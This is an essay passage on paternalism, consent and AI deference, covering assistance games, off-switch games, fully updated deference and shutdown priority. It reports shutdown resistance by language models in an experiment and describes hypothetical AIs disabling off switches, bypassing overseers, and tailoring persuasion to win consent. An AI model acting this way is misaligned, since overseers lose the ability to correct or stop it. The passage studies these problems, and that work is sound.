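Mill's argument from individuality is stronger. He says people develop judgement and self-control only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them, so even a planner with perfect foresight would take away Walter's practice at running his life. Mill admits that someone might be kept on a good path without judgement or self-control, but asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace people with machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, fight battles and say prayers.

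But this treats choosing as one part of a good life, which a planner can weigh against the others. The perfect planner has already counted it, and might conclude that Walter's other decisions give him plenty of practice and send the visitor anyway.

The argument is stronger against a planner that takes over most of people's decisions. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and places everyone under a kind of conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone else. In this scenario, people gradually lose the ability to think critically and make decisions. Krook starts from the assumption that no reward could compensate for the loss of autonomy. A welfarist, who judges actions by their effects on welfare, would reject that assumption.

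### Feinberg and the mistaken refusal

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended consent as authority. Feinberg, in *Legal Paternalism*, compared the state that claims to know its citizens' interests with the parent who says "daddy knows best". Feinberg's later treatise on the criminal law holds that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". For that reason alone, the person must decide what to do with it where other people's interests are not directly involved. The reason has nothing to do with who is better informed, so it applies to the perfect planner as much as to a clumsy one. (Feinberg was mainly concerned with criminal prohibitions and accepted taxes meant to discourage smoking, so applying the idea to a council's welfare programme stretches it.)

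Feinberg allowed some interference, accepting soft paternalism but rejecting hard paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the difference with a case from Mill, in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the danger. On this view, if he knows and still wants to cross, he must be free to do so, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

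Soft paternalism could give a planner with perfect foresight nearly as much power as hard paternalism would. A soft paternalist would have the planner tell Walter what it foresees and accept his answer. But Walter may not believe it, and his refusal would then rest on a mistake about whether he will enjoy the visits. On Feinberg's account, a choice that rests on a mistake about a relevant fact is not fully voluntary, so soft paternalism could allow the planner to override it. The same would be true of most refusals that the planner wanted to override.

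Feinberg's partial answer is that a choice need only be voluntary enough, and that the standard rises with the severity and permanence of the possible harm. Turning away a visitor is a small matter that Walter can reverse next week, so his refusal should stand even though he is wrong. Another answer is to protect every uncoerced choice by a competent adult, however mistaken. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks Feinberg dismissed this position too quickly. The position treats people as most of us treat sovereign countries, which have a right to mismanage their own affairs.

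The planner also knows that Walter will be glad of the visits within a month. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson interprets it, his later gladness doesn't justify them. Young adults who knowingly take up smoking may regret it when they are older, but the choice is theirs to make now. But people can bind their future selves, so Alice's request that her AI assistant refuse her later orders for fast food would have some authority, whereas the assistant's forecast that she would end up content would have none.

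### Hypothetical consent

The planner might argue that Walter would agree if he had its information. Some philosophers justify paternalism in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of compulsory seat belts, which people might accept in advance because they know they tend to undervalue future benefits.

Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), argued that hypothetical agreement has no binding force. He was criticising John Rawls, who defended principles of justice as those people would choose if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, "is no contract at all". Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday because I would have agreed to on Monday.

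Dworkin accepts that hypothetical agreement can draw attention to some other good argument. If poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, one of them may say that everyone would have agreed beforehand to throw the hand in. This means that throwing it in is fair, and the fairness is the reason to do it, rather than the hypothetical agreement. Likewise, "Walter would agree if he were informed" may just mean that the visits are good for him, which the council already knew and which was not enough on its own.

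A doctor who finds someone unconscious and bleeding is an exception. If there is every reason to think the patient would consent to a transfusion, Dworkin regards that as important in justifying it, because the patient loses nothing by not being asked. This comes closer to what a very good predictor could offer, which is a reliable forecast of what people would say. But unlike the doctor, the planner can ask. Someone who correctly predicts that a neighbour would lend them the car, and takes it without asking, has still denied the neighbour the chance to say no. In Walter's case the forecast is irrelevant, because he has already refused.

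### What refusals cost

Respecting people's refusals can also harm them, though the argument so far has treated wrongful interference as the thing to avoid. Suppose 30 pensioners turn the visitor away because they mistake her for a debt collector, and each would have gained 2 points of life satisfaction for a year. If the council respects their refusals, together they forgo 60 WELLBYs, the Treasury's units of wellbeing. They are as lonely as they would be if the council had taken away visits they already had.

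In support, Arneson argues that any right protects an interest, which a violation can damage a lot or hardly at all. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every detail of life are both paternalistic, but only the theocracy leaves people with little control over their lives. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the benefit to the person is enormous. Careful choice is also an unreliable route to a good life, because people can do well by luck without ever thinking hard about a decision, and bad luck can make a whole series of fully voluntary choices end in disaster.

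There is also an argument from fairness. Some people are much better at making choices than others, through no merit of their own, and Arneson thinks an absolute right to make one's own mistakes looks more plausible than it should when philosophers ignore this. The woman who told Fabian and colleagues that she had once thought her domestic abuse was normal might well have refused help at the time, and it is hard to believe that the best response to such a refusal is always for the helper to leave.

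How much consent adds to a prediction of benefit depends partly on what makes a life good. Arneson concedes that if a good life is one in which people get what they want, it is more plausible that their rights should always come first. But if some things are worth having whether or not people want them, pushing someone towards those things can turn a grim life into a good one.

Arneson concludes that hard paternalism is sometimes permissible or even required, which is a much weaker claim than recommending it as a general policy. This seems right about the perfect planner. Walter's consent should decide whether the visits go ahead, since they offer him a modest gain and intrude significantly into his home. But only someone with an unusually strict view would let him die to honour a refusal based on a simple misunderstanding.

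An ordinary planner can't safely use the same exception. Suppose the council allows it to overrule people whenever the predicted benefit is enormous. Because of the optimiser's curse, the cases that pass this test will include those where the planner has most overestimated the benefit, so it will often overrule people who were right to refuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even someone who cares only about consequences may reject a rule that permits good interference if nobody can tell the good cases from the bad.

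### Nudging

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed using nudges to help people without forcing them. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently, without removing an option or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, more staff save for a pension when employers enrol them automatically and let them leave. The council could write to isolated pensioners to say that a visitor will call on Tuesday unless they return a card. Many who would never have applied for a visit would get one, and those who objected could still refuse.

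Critics worry that nudges often work without people's knowledge, or by exploiting poor reasoning. In one experiment, office workers paid for more of their coffee when a picture of eyes hung above the pot, and most either had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying. Automatic enrolment works partly because people tend to stick with whatever they have, so staying enrolled is weak evidence that they want a pension. But nudges can at least work without secrecy. In a study of end-of-life care choices, a default was just as effective when people learned that someone had chosen it for its usual effect.

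Sunstein's main defence is that nudges are inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some way. A form must have some default, and a canteen must put some food at eye level. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that this confuses having an arrangement with having someone design it. Many old cities grew without a planner. The wording of a question also does not always matter much. Researchers have found it difficult to produce large framing effects, and some argue that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Sunstein also holds that there may be no coherent difference between acting and failing to act. Koralus answers that a liberal government has to recognise one, because there are many things it could prevent but has no right to prevent.

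Koralus's greater concern is AI that frames choices for everyone, all day, as an "autocomplete for life". People would no longer set their own priorities, and society would lose the benefit of many people trying different things and learning from the results. This concern assumes that nudges are powerful, whereas Koralus's other argument assumes they are weak. Both could be right if AI systems are much better at influencing people than government teams are, but this needs testing.

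A system can get more people to consent by tailoring its message to each person. Suppose each of four letters would persuade 60% of 1,000 pensioners to accept a visitor, and that a person's response to one letter doesn't depend on their response to the others. If everybody gets the same letter, 600 accept. If a system can predict which letter will work on whom, only people who would resist all four refuse, so about 974 accept (1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974). Nobody lost an option and everyone could still refuse, so this tailoring would pass a rule that checks only whether people are free to refuse.

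Laukkonen and colleagues would allow guidance that users have authorised to help them act on their own longer-term goals, which they contrast with imposing goals on users. Someone who asks for help saving more has approved the purpose of a nudge, and perhaps the method. If a system infers the purpose from the person's behaviour instead, that purpose is only a guess. Laukkonen and colleagues also warn that designers can build hidden values into a system and then excuse its nudges as benevolent.

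### Consent by a whole town

Walter can refuse a visitor without affecting his neighbours, but a decision about the park affects the whole town because it has only one market site. Suppose demolition would release a little asbestos dust and put all 10,000 residents at slight risk. If each resident were 99.9% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance of unanimous agreement would be 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Leaving the old roof up is also risky, and someone would object. A rule that forbids imposing any risk without everyone's consent would therefore forbid both options. It would also give each resident a veto that they could sell.

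Mill thought people could settle matters that concern only themselves by mutual agreement, but he did not require unanimity once someone's conduct harms the interests of others. Society can then ask whether interfering would promote the general welfare. He also thought majorities more reliable when a policy affects everyone, because voters need only judge their own interests. When they vote on how someone else should live, they are judging what is good for another person, and are as likely to be wrong as right. So the town could reasonably vote on the park, but not on whether Walter must have visitors.

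A vote replaces each person's veto with an equal share in the decision. If 6,000 people vote for the park and 4,000 vote against it, the 4,000 have not consented to it. At most they have accepted the procedure, and if the council only assumes that they would have accepted it, Dworkin's objection applies. This is a reason to exclude some matters from voting altogether.

An opt-out gives people a chance to object instead of asking their permission. It suits decisions the council can make separately for each person, such as whose records the planner uses, but not decisions that apply to the whole town, such as whether it has a market. It also treats people who don't reply as having agreed, even if they never opened the letter.

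When a change is reversible, people who didn't agree to it beforehand can still stop it later. Mill's reason for refusing to enforce a contract of slavery explains why that power matters. A person's voluntary choice to enter an arrangement is evidence that it is at least endurable, and so is their decision to stay. People who sell themselves into slavery can't leave, so their staying isn't evidence that they find it endurable. For similar reasons, Mill doubted that any agreement, except those about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. The council can lay turf for one summer and let residents call for the market's return. But a trader who has gone bankrupt by September can't return, so even a reversible trial needs some protection for the people who would bear the losses first.

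### The liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that one of these difficulties remains even when everyone's preferences are known. In his example, two people called Prude and Lewd have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

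| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the planner lets each person decide whether to read the book. Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it personally, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. If the planner also follows the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it, Prude reading it must rank above Lewd reading it. The ranking is then circular, as Econlib explains, so whichever option the planner picks, another ranks above it.

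Sen's theorem shows that no rule for turning individual preferences into social choices can accept every possible set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. Mapping Ignorance reports a later result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who showed that the conflict can return even if each person is allowed to describe the same events differently.

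A planner that maximises satisfied preferences would make Prude read the book, and both Prude and Lewd do prefer this to Lewd reading it. But Prude never agreed to read it. Some of Sen's critics reply that the two could sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. This would get them the outcome they both prefer without violating anyone's rights, although someone would have to enforce the contract, since Prude would rather throw the book away once it arrived. This reply supports the idea that consent has authority, because their preferences are the same before and after the contract, and only the agreement makes it acceptable to hold Prude to reading the book.

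Another way to avoid the paradox is to ignore preferences about other people's private affairs, since it can't arise without them. But the planner would have to decide what counts as private. For example, residents who dislike the noise from a neighbour's party have a preference about someone else's behaviour, and most councils would want to count it.

### When the planner has shaped the answer

A yes is evidence of benefit only if people say it more often when a proposal would help them than when it wouldn't. Suppose the planner thinks a proposal has an even chance of helping someone. If 80% of the people the proposal would help say yes, and only 20% of the others do, a yes raises that chance to 80%. Now suppose the planner has become so persuasive that 97% of the people the proposal would help say yes, and so do 95% of the others. More people consent than before, but a yes raises the chance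 to only 97 / (97 + 95), or about 51%.

Consent adds little to a prediction of benefit when the methods used to obtain it would also have produced a yes to a bad proposal. Flattery and well-timed letters tend to work whether the proposal is good or bad. A doctor who explains an operation also influences the patient, but true and relevant information usually doesn't cause this problem, because it would count against a bad proposal.

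Mill saw a version of the problem in gambling houses. He thought adults should be free to gamble, but that the state might have grounds to protect them from people who make a living by encouraging it. He found the arguments on both sides strong and did not fully settle the matter. A planner scored on how many residents agree to its proposals has a similar interest in persuading them.

Krook's harsher example is American slavery, whose defenders claimed that enslaved people were happy. Observers from the North remarked on their singing. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. Slaveholders controlled what enslaved people could safely say, which was reason enough to distrust any report of contentment.

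The perfect planner could more subtly change Walter until he sincerely wanted the visits and really did benefit from them. It would not need his consent as evidence of the benefit, and the consent would be suspect as authority because the planner had decided what Walter would decide. One test, adapted from a suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether he would reject the influence, and stop being moved by it, if he knew how it worked. This test catches some manipulation but not all, since a planner able to change what Walter wants might, as with Alice, also change what he thinks of its methods.

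The council could make Walter's answer more informative by asking him before the planner has had much chance to influence him. It could also have someone else explain the visits and ask the question, preferably someone who gains nothing if he says yes.

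## AI that stays uncertain about the objective and defers to people

When Walter turned down the visits, the planner lowered its estimate of the chance that they would help him from 80% to 40%. It could learn from his refusal only because it was unsure to begin with. Some AI researchers want to build machines with this kind of uncertainty, so that a machine has its own reasons to ask people what they want and to let them stop it.

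### Russell's three principles

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for such machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. The town planner violates the second principle because it treats the survey score as what residents want.

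An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal, θ, that only the human knows. The machine begins with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the human act. Both players try to maximise

E[sum over time of γ^t × R(state, human's action, machine's action; θ)],

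where R is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the players share a reward, the human may choose an action partly to show the machine what to do, and the machine may ask a question or wait because the answer will help it later. The basic game has only one human, so it doesn't say what to do when residents disagree.

### The off-switch game

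A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would remove this reason. In its model, a robot can carry out its plan immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

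Let U be the plan's value to the human, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth E[U], the average value of the plan according to the robot's beliefs. If the robot defers, a human who judges correctly will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse on average than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

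Suppose the town planner thinks that a new park has an 80% chance of making residents 10 units better off and a 20% chance of making them 30 units worse off. If the planner builds the park without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If a councillor who always judges correctly can veto the park, residents gain 10 when it is good and lose nothing when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

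Deferring helps the planner only because the councillor's decision depends on whether the park is good. If the councillor tossed a coin, deferring would be worth 1 on average, compared with 2 for going ahead. The robot therefore has no reason to welcome a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning. A planner that was certain the park was good would also gain nothing by deferring to a perfect councillor, and would expect to lose by deferring to one who sometimes made mistakes.

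### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. In the simplest case, the councillor makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the park is good or bad. Residents then gain 10 with probability 0.8 × (1 − e) and lose 30 with probability 0.2 × e, so deferring is worth

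8 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 8 − 14e.

This is more than 2 when e is below 6/14, or about 43%. A planner that is 80% sure should therefore defer even to a councillor who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Suppose the planner has gathered more evidence and is 99% sure that the park is good. Going ahead is worth 9.9 − 0.3 = 9.6, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e. The planner should therefore defer only if the councillor's error rate is below about 3%, and few people judge public projects that accurately.

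If the planner is right 99% of the time, residents are better off when it ignores a councillor who errs 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But suppose the planner is overconfident and the park's real chance of being good is still 80%. The planner expects 9.6 units if it doesn't ask the councillor and 9.39 if it does, so it doesn't ask, for an expected gain of 0.21. Residents then get 2 units on average, instead of the 7.3 they would have got if it had asked.

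Asking this councillor wouldn't help if the planner then followed its own estimate. A veto would lower the planner's confidence from 99% to about 84%, so it would conclude that the councillor had probably made a mistake. The park would still have a positive expected value, and the planner would go ahead with it.

A single error rate is crude, because people are more likely to overlook a small harm than a disaster. Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible person as someone who sometimes aims for the worst result, which Benavoli and colleagues find unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows the plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the councillor wrongly vetoes a good park 27% of the time, but wrongly approves a bad one only 5% of the time. With these error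 rates, deferring is worth about 5.6 for the planner that is 80% sure, still far more than 2.

A robot made as uncertain as possible would always defer to people, but it could also be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot that is too uncertain can't tell which plan is worth proposing, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

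Asking also takes up people's time. A perfect councillor's veto is worth 6 units to the planner that is 80% sure, but only 0.3 to the one that is 99% sure. If the time spent on each question takes away half a unit, the more confident planner will stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking has any downside, however small, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs. They therefore advise against building machines that hold only a single best estimate of what people want. Such a machine never deferred in 1,000 simulated games.

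### Fully updated deference

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a limitation of its model, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the plan. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into an objection to the whole approach. It describes an AI that thinks one of three goals is right and starts pursuing the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, the AI concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely.

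To put invented numbers on the example, suppose the AI would achieve 10 units by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 5 by compromising between the two. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal less skilfully and achieve 6. Shutting down is the best of these options. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 10, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to choose shutdown.

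The AI defers to people only because it believes that what they do depends on the right goal. If so, it can learn the goal by watching them, and designers who convinced it otherwise would remove its reason to defer. An AI that foresees learning the goal might resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

If the right goal is on the AI's list and the AI identifies it, people do get 10 units instead of 6. They might still complain that the AI had no authority to refuse, but it would be right about what was good for them. The greater danger is that every goal on the list is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is sure humans want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Because it never doubts that they want paperclips, it asks only for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone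 and makes red paperclips.

Russell replied in the same post that an AI could be this certain only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people actually want. An AI with broader initial beliefs would be cautious, ask permission and keep learning. He also pointed out that the off-switch argument applies to a plan to stay switched on and learn more, because people might have good reason to stop that plan too, for example if the AI is blocking a railway line.

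Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop deferring without being certain. It only has to expect that further evidence won't be worth the effort of collecting it, and it can predict that it will reach that point. Russell's reply about the railway line works while the AI is seriously unsure whether staying on would do harm. But an AI that is 99% sure that staying on would be harmless is in the same position as the confident planner, and may defer only to people who almost never make mistakes.

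Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI a good way of learning what people value. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but people can write a procedure that provably finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he thinks nobody knows such a rule. He thinks an AI following any rule that people can currently state would finish learning with an estimate far from what humans value.

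Russell added that if the AI's final objective was only 0.1% wrong, people would still get 99.9% of the value available, far more than they could achieve alone. That is true if the 0.1% measures how much value people lose when the AI maximises its objective. Designers can more easily check how often the AI agrees with people, but frequent agreement doesn't guarantee that this loss is small. Cross and colleagues proved that an agent can be right about all but one of a million states and still choose the worst one.

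Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct. That seems hard to rule out, given how many theories of welfare leave out something people care about. Uncertainty still helps protect people early on, when the machine has the least information about them. But this protection weakens as the machine becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified, so it can't replace an off switch that works regardless of what the machine believes.

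### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A machine can also be uncertain about what its designers meant. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind and make sure it works there. The objective is good evidence of what they want in those situations, but weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

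*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the method. The machine assumes that its stated objective leads to roughly the right behaviour in the setting the designers had in mind. It then considers possible true objectives and asks how likely each would have made the designers write what they did:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective, original setting) × P(true objective).

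Suppose the council tested its instruction to maximise life satisfaction on proposals for buses, benches and debt advice. The council might care only about satisfaction, or it might also care about friendships at the market. None of the test proposals affected the market, so the council would have written the same instruction in either case. If, before reading the instruction, the planner gave a 20% chance that the council also cares about these friendships, its estimate should still be 20% afterwards.

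That uncertainty won't necessarily make the planner cautious. Suppose replacing the market with a park is worth 3 units if only satisfaction matters and −8 if friendships matter too. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8, so a planner that maximises it will demolish the market. Unless the planner can learn more about its objective, it will behave as if the probability-weighted average of the possible objectives were the true one.

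Inverse reward design therefore makes the planner risk-averse. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as choosing the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −8 for the park and 0 for keeping the market, so the planner keeps the market. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues report that their version helped reduce harmful side effects when the stated objective was wrong.

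This caution can go too far. If the list of hypotheses is long enough, almost every proposal is terrible under one of them, so the planner does nothing. It may not even ask for help. If there is any chance that the councillor would approve a bad park, the worst case for asking is −8 and the worst case for switching itself off is 0, so the planner would switch itself off.

The off-switch result thus depends on the robot maximising expected value, as well as on its uncertainty about the objective. The robot defers because free information never lowers the expected value of its best choice, so a robot that doesn't maximise expected value may lack this reason to defer. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) cites Neth among the writers who argue that shutting down AI systems may be harder than it appears.

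### Wrong models of people

Inverse reward design protects the market only if someone has put friendship on the planner's list of hypotheses. Assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), have the same weakness. In the original version, the machine is given the correct formula for the human's reward and has to learn only the numbers in it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops this assumption and lets the machine's formula differ from the human's. If the formulas differ, even learning the numbers perfectly may not reveal what the human wants.

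Suppose the planner's formula contains only life satisfaction and cost. If two thousand residents sign a petition against the park, the planner can learn only how they weigh satisfaction against cost. It might infer that they are very worried about council tax and propose a cheaper park.

The machine also needs a model of how people's choices depend on what they want. Standard models assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose better options more often, by a fixed formula. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real behaviour is more complicated than any model in common use, and analyse how far it can depart from each one before the machine draws false conclusions. It would be hard to use any of these models to interpret the behaviour of the Cornell students who chose a practical career over the one they expected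 to make them happier.

### What each side knows

So far the councillor has known everything relevant to the decision. Now suppose the planner wants to close the market for a month to repair the roof. The planner's sensors show whether the roof is safe, and the councillor knows whether the traders could survive the closure, but the two can't share this information. All four combinations of roof safety and trader survival are equally likely.

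| | Traders would survive | Traders would go bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Roof unsafe | 5 | 2 |
| Roof safe | 1 | −10 |

If the planner always asks, the councillor allows the closure when the traders would survive and vetoes it when they would go bankrupt, because in that case the closure is worth (2 − 10) / 2 = −4 on average. The expected value of always asking is (5 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. If the planner instead closes the market without asking when the roof is unsafe, and asks only when it is safe, the expected value is (5 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2. The planner therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the councillor, even though the councillor makes no errors of reasoning.

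*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen with a perfectly rational human. An AI loses nothing by deferring to such a human if the human knows everything it knows, so showing the councillor the sensor readings would solve the problem in the market example. But the paper also gives cases in which partly closing the gap in knowledge, by giving the human more information or the AI less, makes the AI defer less.

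In practice, the councillor also cannot tell from the outside whether a planner is closing the market because it has correctly identified a dangerous roof or because it is overconfident. An inspection could settle this, but the traders may be bankrupt by the time it is done.

### People who can't rank the options

An assistance game usually assumes that the human could rank any two outcomes. But some residents may be unable to rank the park and the market, because each is better in a way that matters to them and they have no common scale for the two.

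Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with several utility functions at once. In one of their examples, which has two functions, an option that scores 9.5 and 3.1 is better than one that scores 7.3 and 1.8 because it scores higher on both. But it is neither better nor worse than an option that scores 9.1 and 8.9, because each scores higher on one function.

Surveys and chatbot training usually force people to pick one option. A resident who can't rank the park and the market may pick the park on Monday and the market on Friday, and a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat one of those answers as an error. If people answered the same question twice and erred independently with probability e each time, their answers would differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, which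 would imply error rates of about 3% to 11%. Even an error rate of about 3% is just high enough to make the planner that is 99% sure stop deferring. But some participants may have changed their answers because they couldn't rank the options, which wouldn't be an error.

Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they can't choose, and would have the machine learn several utility functions. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this only postpones the problem. The site can't hold both the park and the market, so to act, the machine must weight the utility functions, choose arbitrarily or ask people. Spizzirri thinks that asking about every decision is impractical, and that assuming people have a utility function is a value judgement disguised as a modelling choice.

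The objection is strongest for a machine that makes thousands of small decisions a day. It is weaker for the market, because a council can hold a vote on one large decision. A machine that recognises which options people can't rank at least knows which decisions to hand back to them. (Rules for choosing between conflicting moral theories are a related matter.)

### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues also propose a reason for machines to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on uncertainty. In standard utility theory, enough of one good can always outweigh another. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 units, a machine will disobey for a task worth 1,001. They would instead give obedience lexical priority, so that the machine first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers everything else only to break ties. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean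 because one value is infinitely larger than another.

The machine must also prefer to shut down if the human tells it to and to keep working otherwise, so that it has no reason to press its own off switch. This would answer the objection from fully updated deference, since the machine would obey however much it had learned. But Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from data about people's choices. Infinite priority also has a strange consequence when the machine is unsure whether its actions will count as obedience. If it ranks options first by their chance of obeying, it will abandon all its useful work to raise that chance by one in a billion.

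Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to make systems much less useful, and that the evidence so far doesn't establish that they are worth that loss. In one experiment he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

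An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, roughly a verbal form of lexical priority, reduced its figure to 2%. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and that researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI systems generally resist shutdown. But the original instructions would have seemed clear enough to most people writing them, and a planner's users can't count on finding the right wording before they need it.

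### Assistance games in practice

Assistance games are usually too hard to solve exactly, because the machine has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten also reported the criticism that nobody knew how to fit them into modern AI training. Researchers have since made progress on both problems.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft. A simulated human knows which structure to build, and the assistant has to work it out. There are about 10^400 possible structures, whereas most earlier research on assistance games considered only a few possible goals. In tests on structures not in the training data, the assistant itself completed 27% of the goal, and the simulated human took an average of 158 actions. It was more effective than an assistant trained with carefully tuned PPO, a standard reinforcement learning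 algorithm.

This is good evidence that researchers can train assistants to cope with a huge number of possible goals. But the researchers supplied both the range of goals and the simulated human, which they had trained to imitate people, so the work does not test what happens when an assistant's priors are wrong.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of assistance games that a machine can solve quickly. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

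Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a 20% chance, and the human places a block at the side. Someone building the wide shape would always do this, while someone building the tall shape would do it half the time, since they could start with either block. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. The robot would also have completed the tall shape if the human had started with the top block, so a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape less than a one-third chance, however rational it assumes the human to be.

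The robot can solve this problem by assuming that the human is trying to communicate. Someone who wants the tall shape can make that clear by placing the top block first. If they place a side block, the robot concludes that they want the wide shape. It now builds the right shape every time, however unlikely it considered that shape at the start. The method works in one step if every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

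The proof assumes a perfectly rational human, and the demonstration involved only two goals and no real people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about robots that read human actions as signals, but argue that such robots give people more control even when the assumption is inaccurate. That is true only for someone who has learned the signalling convention.

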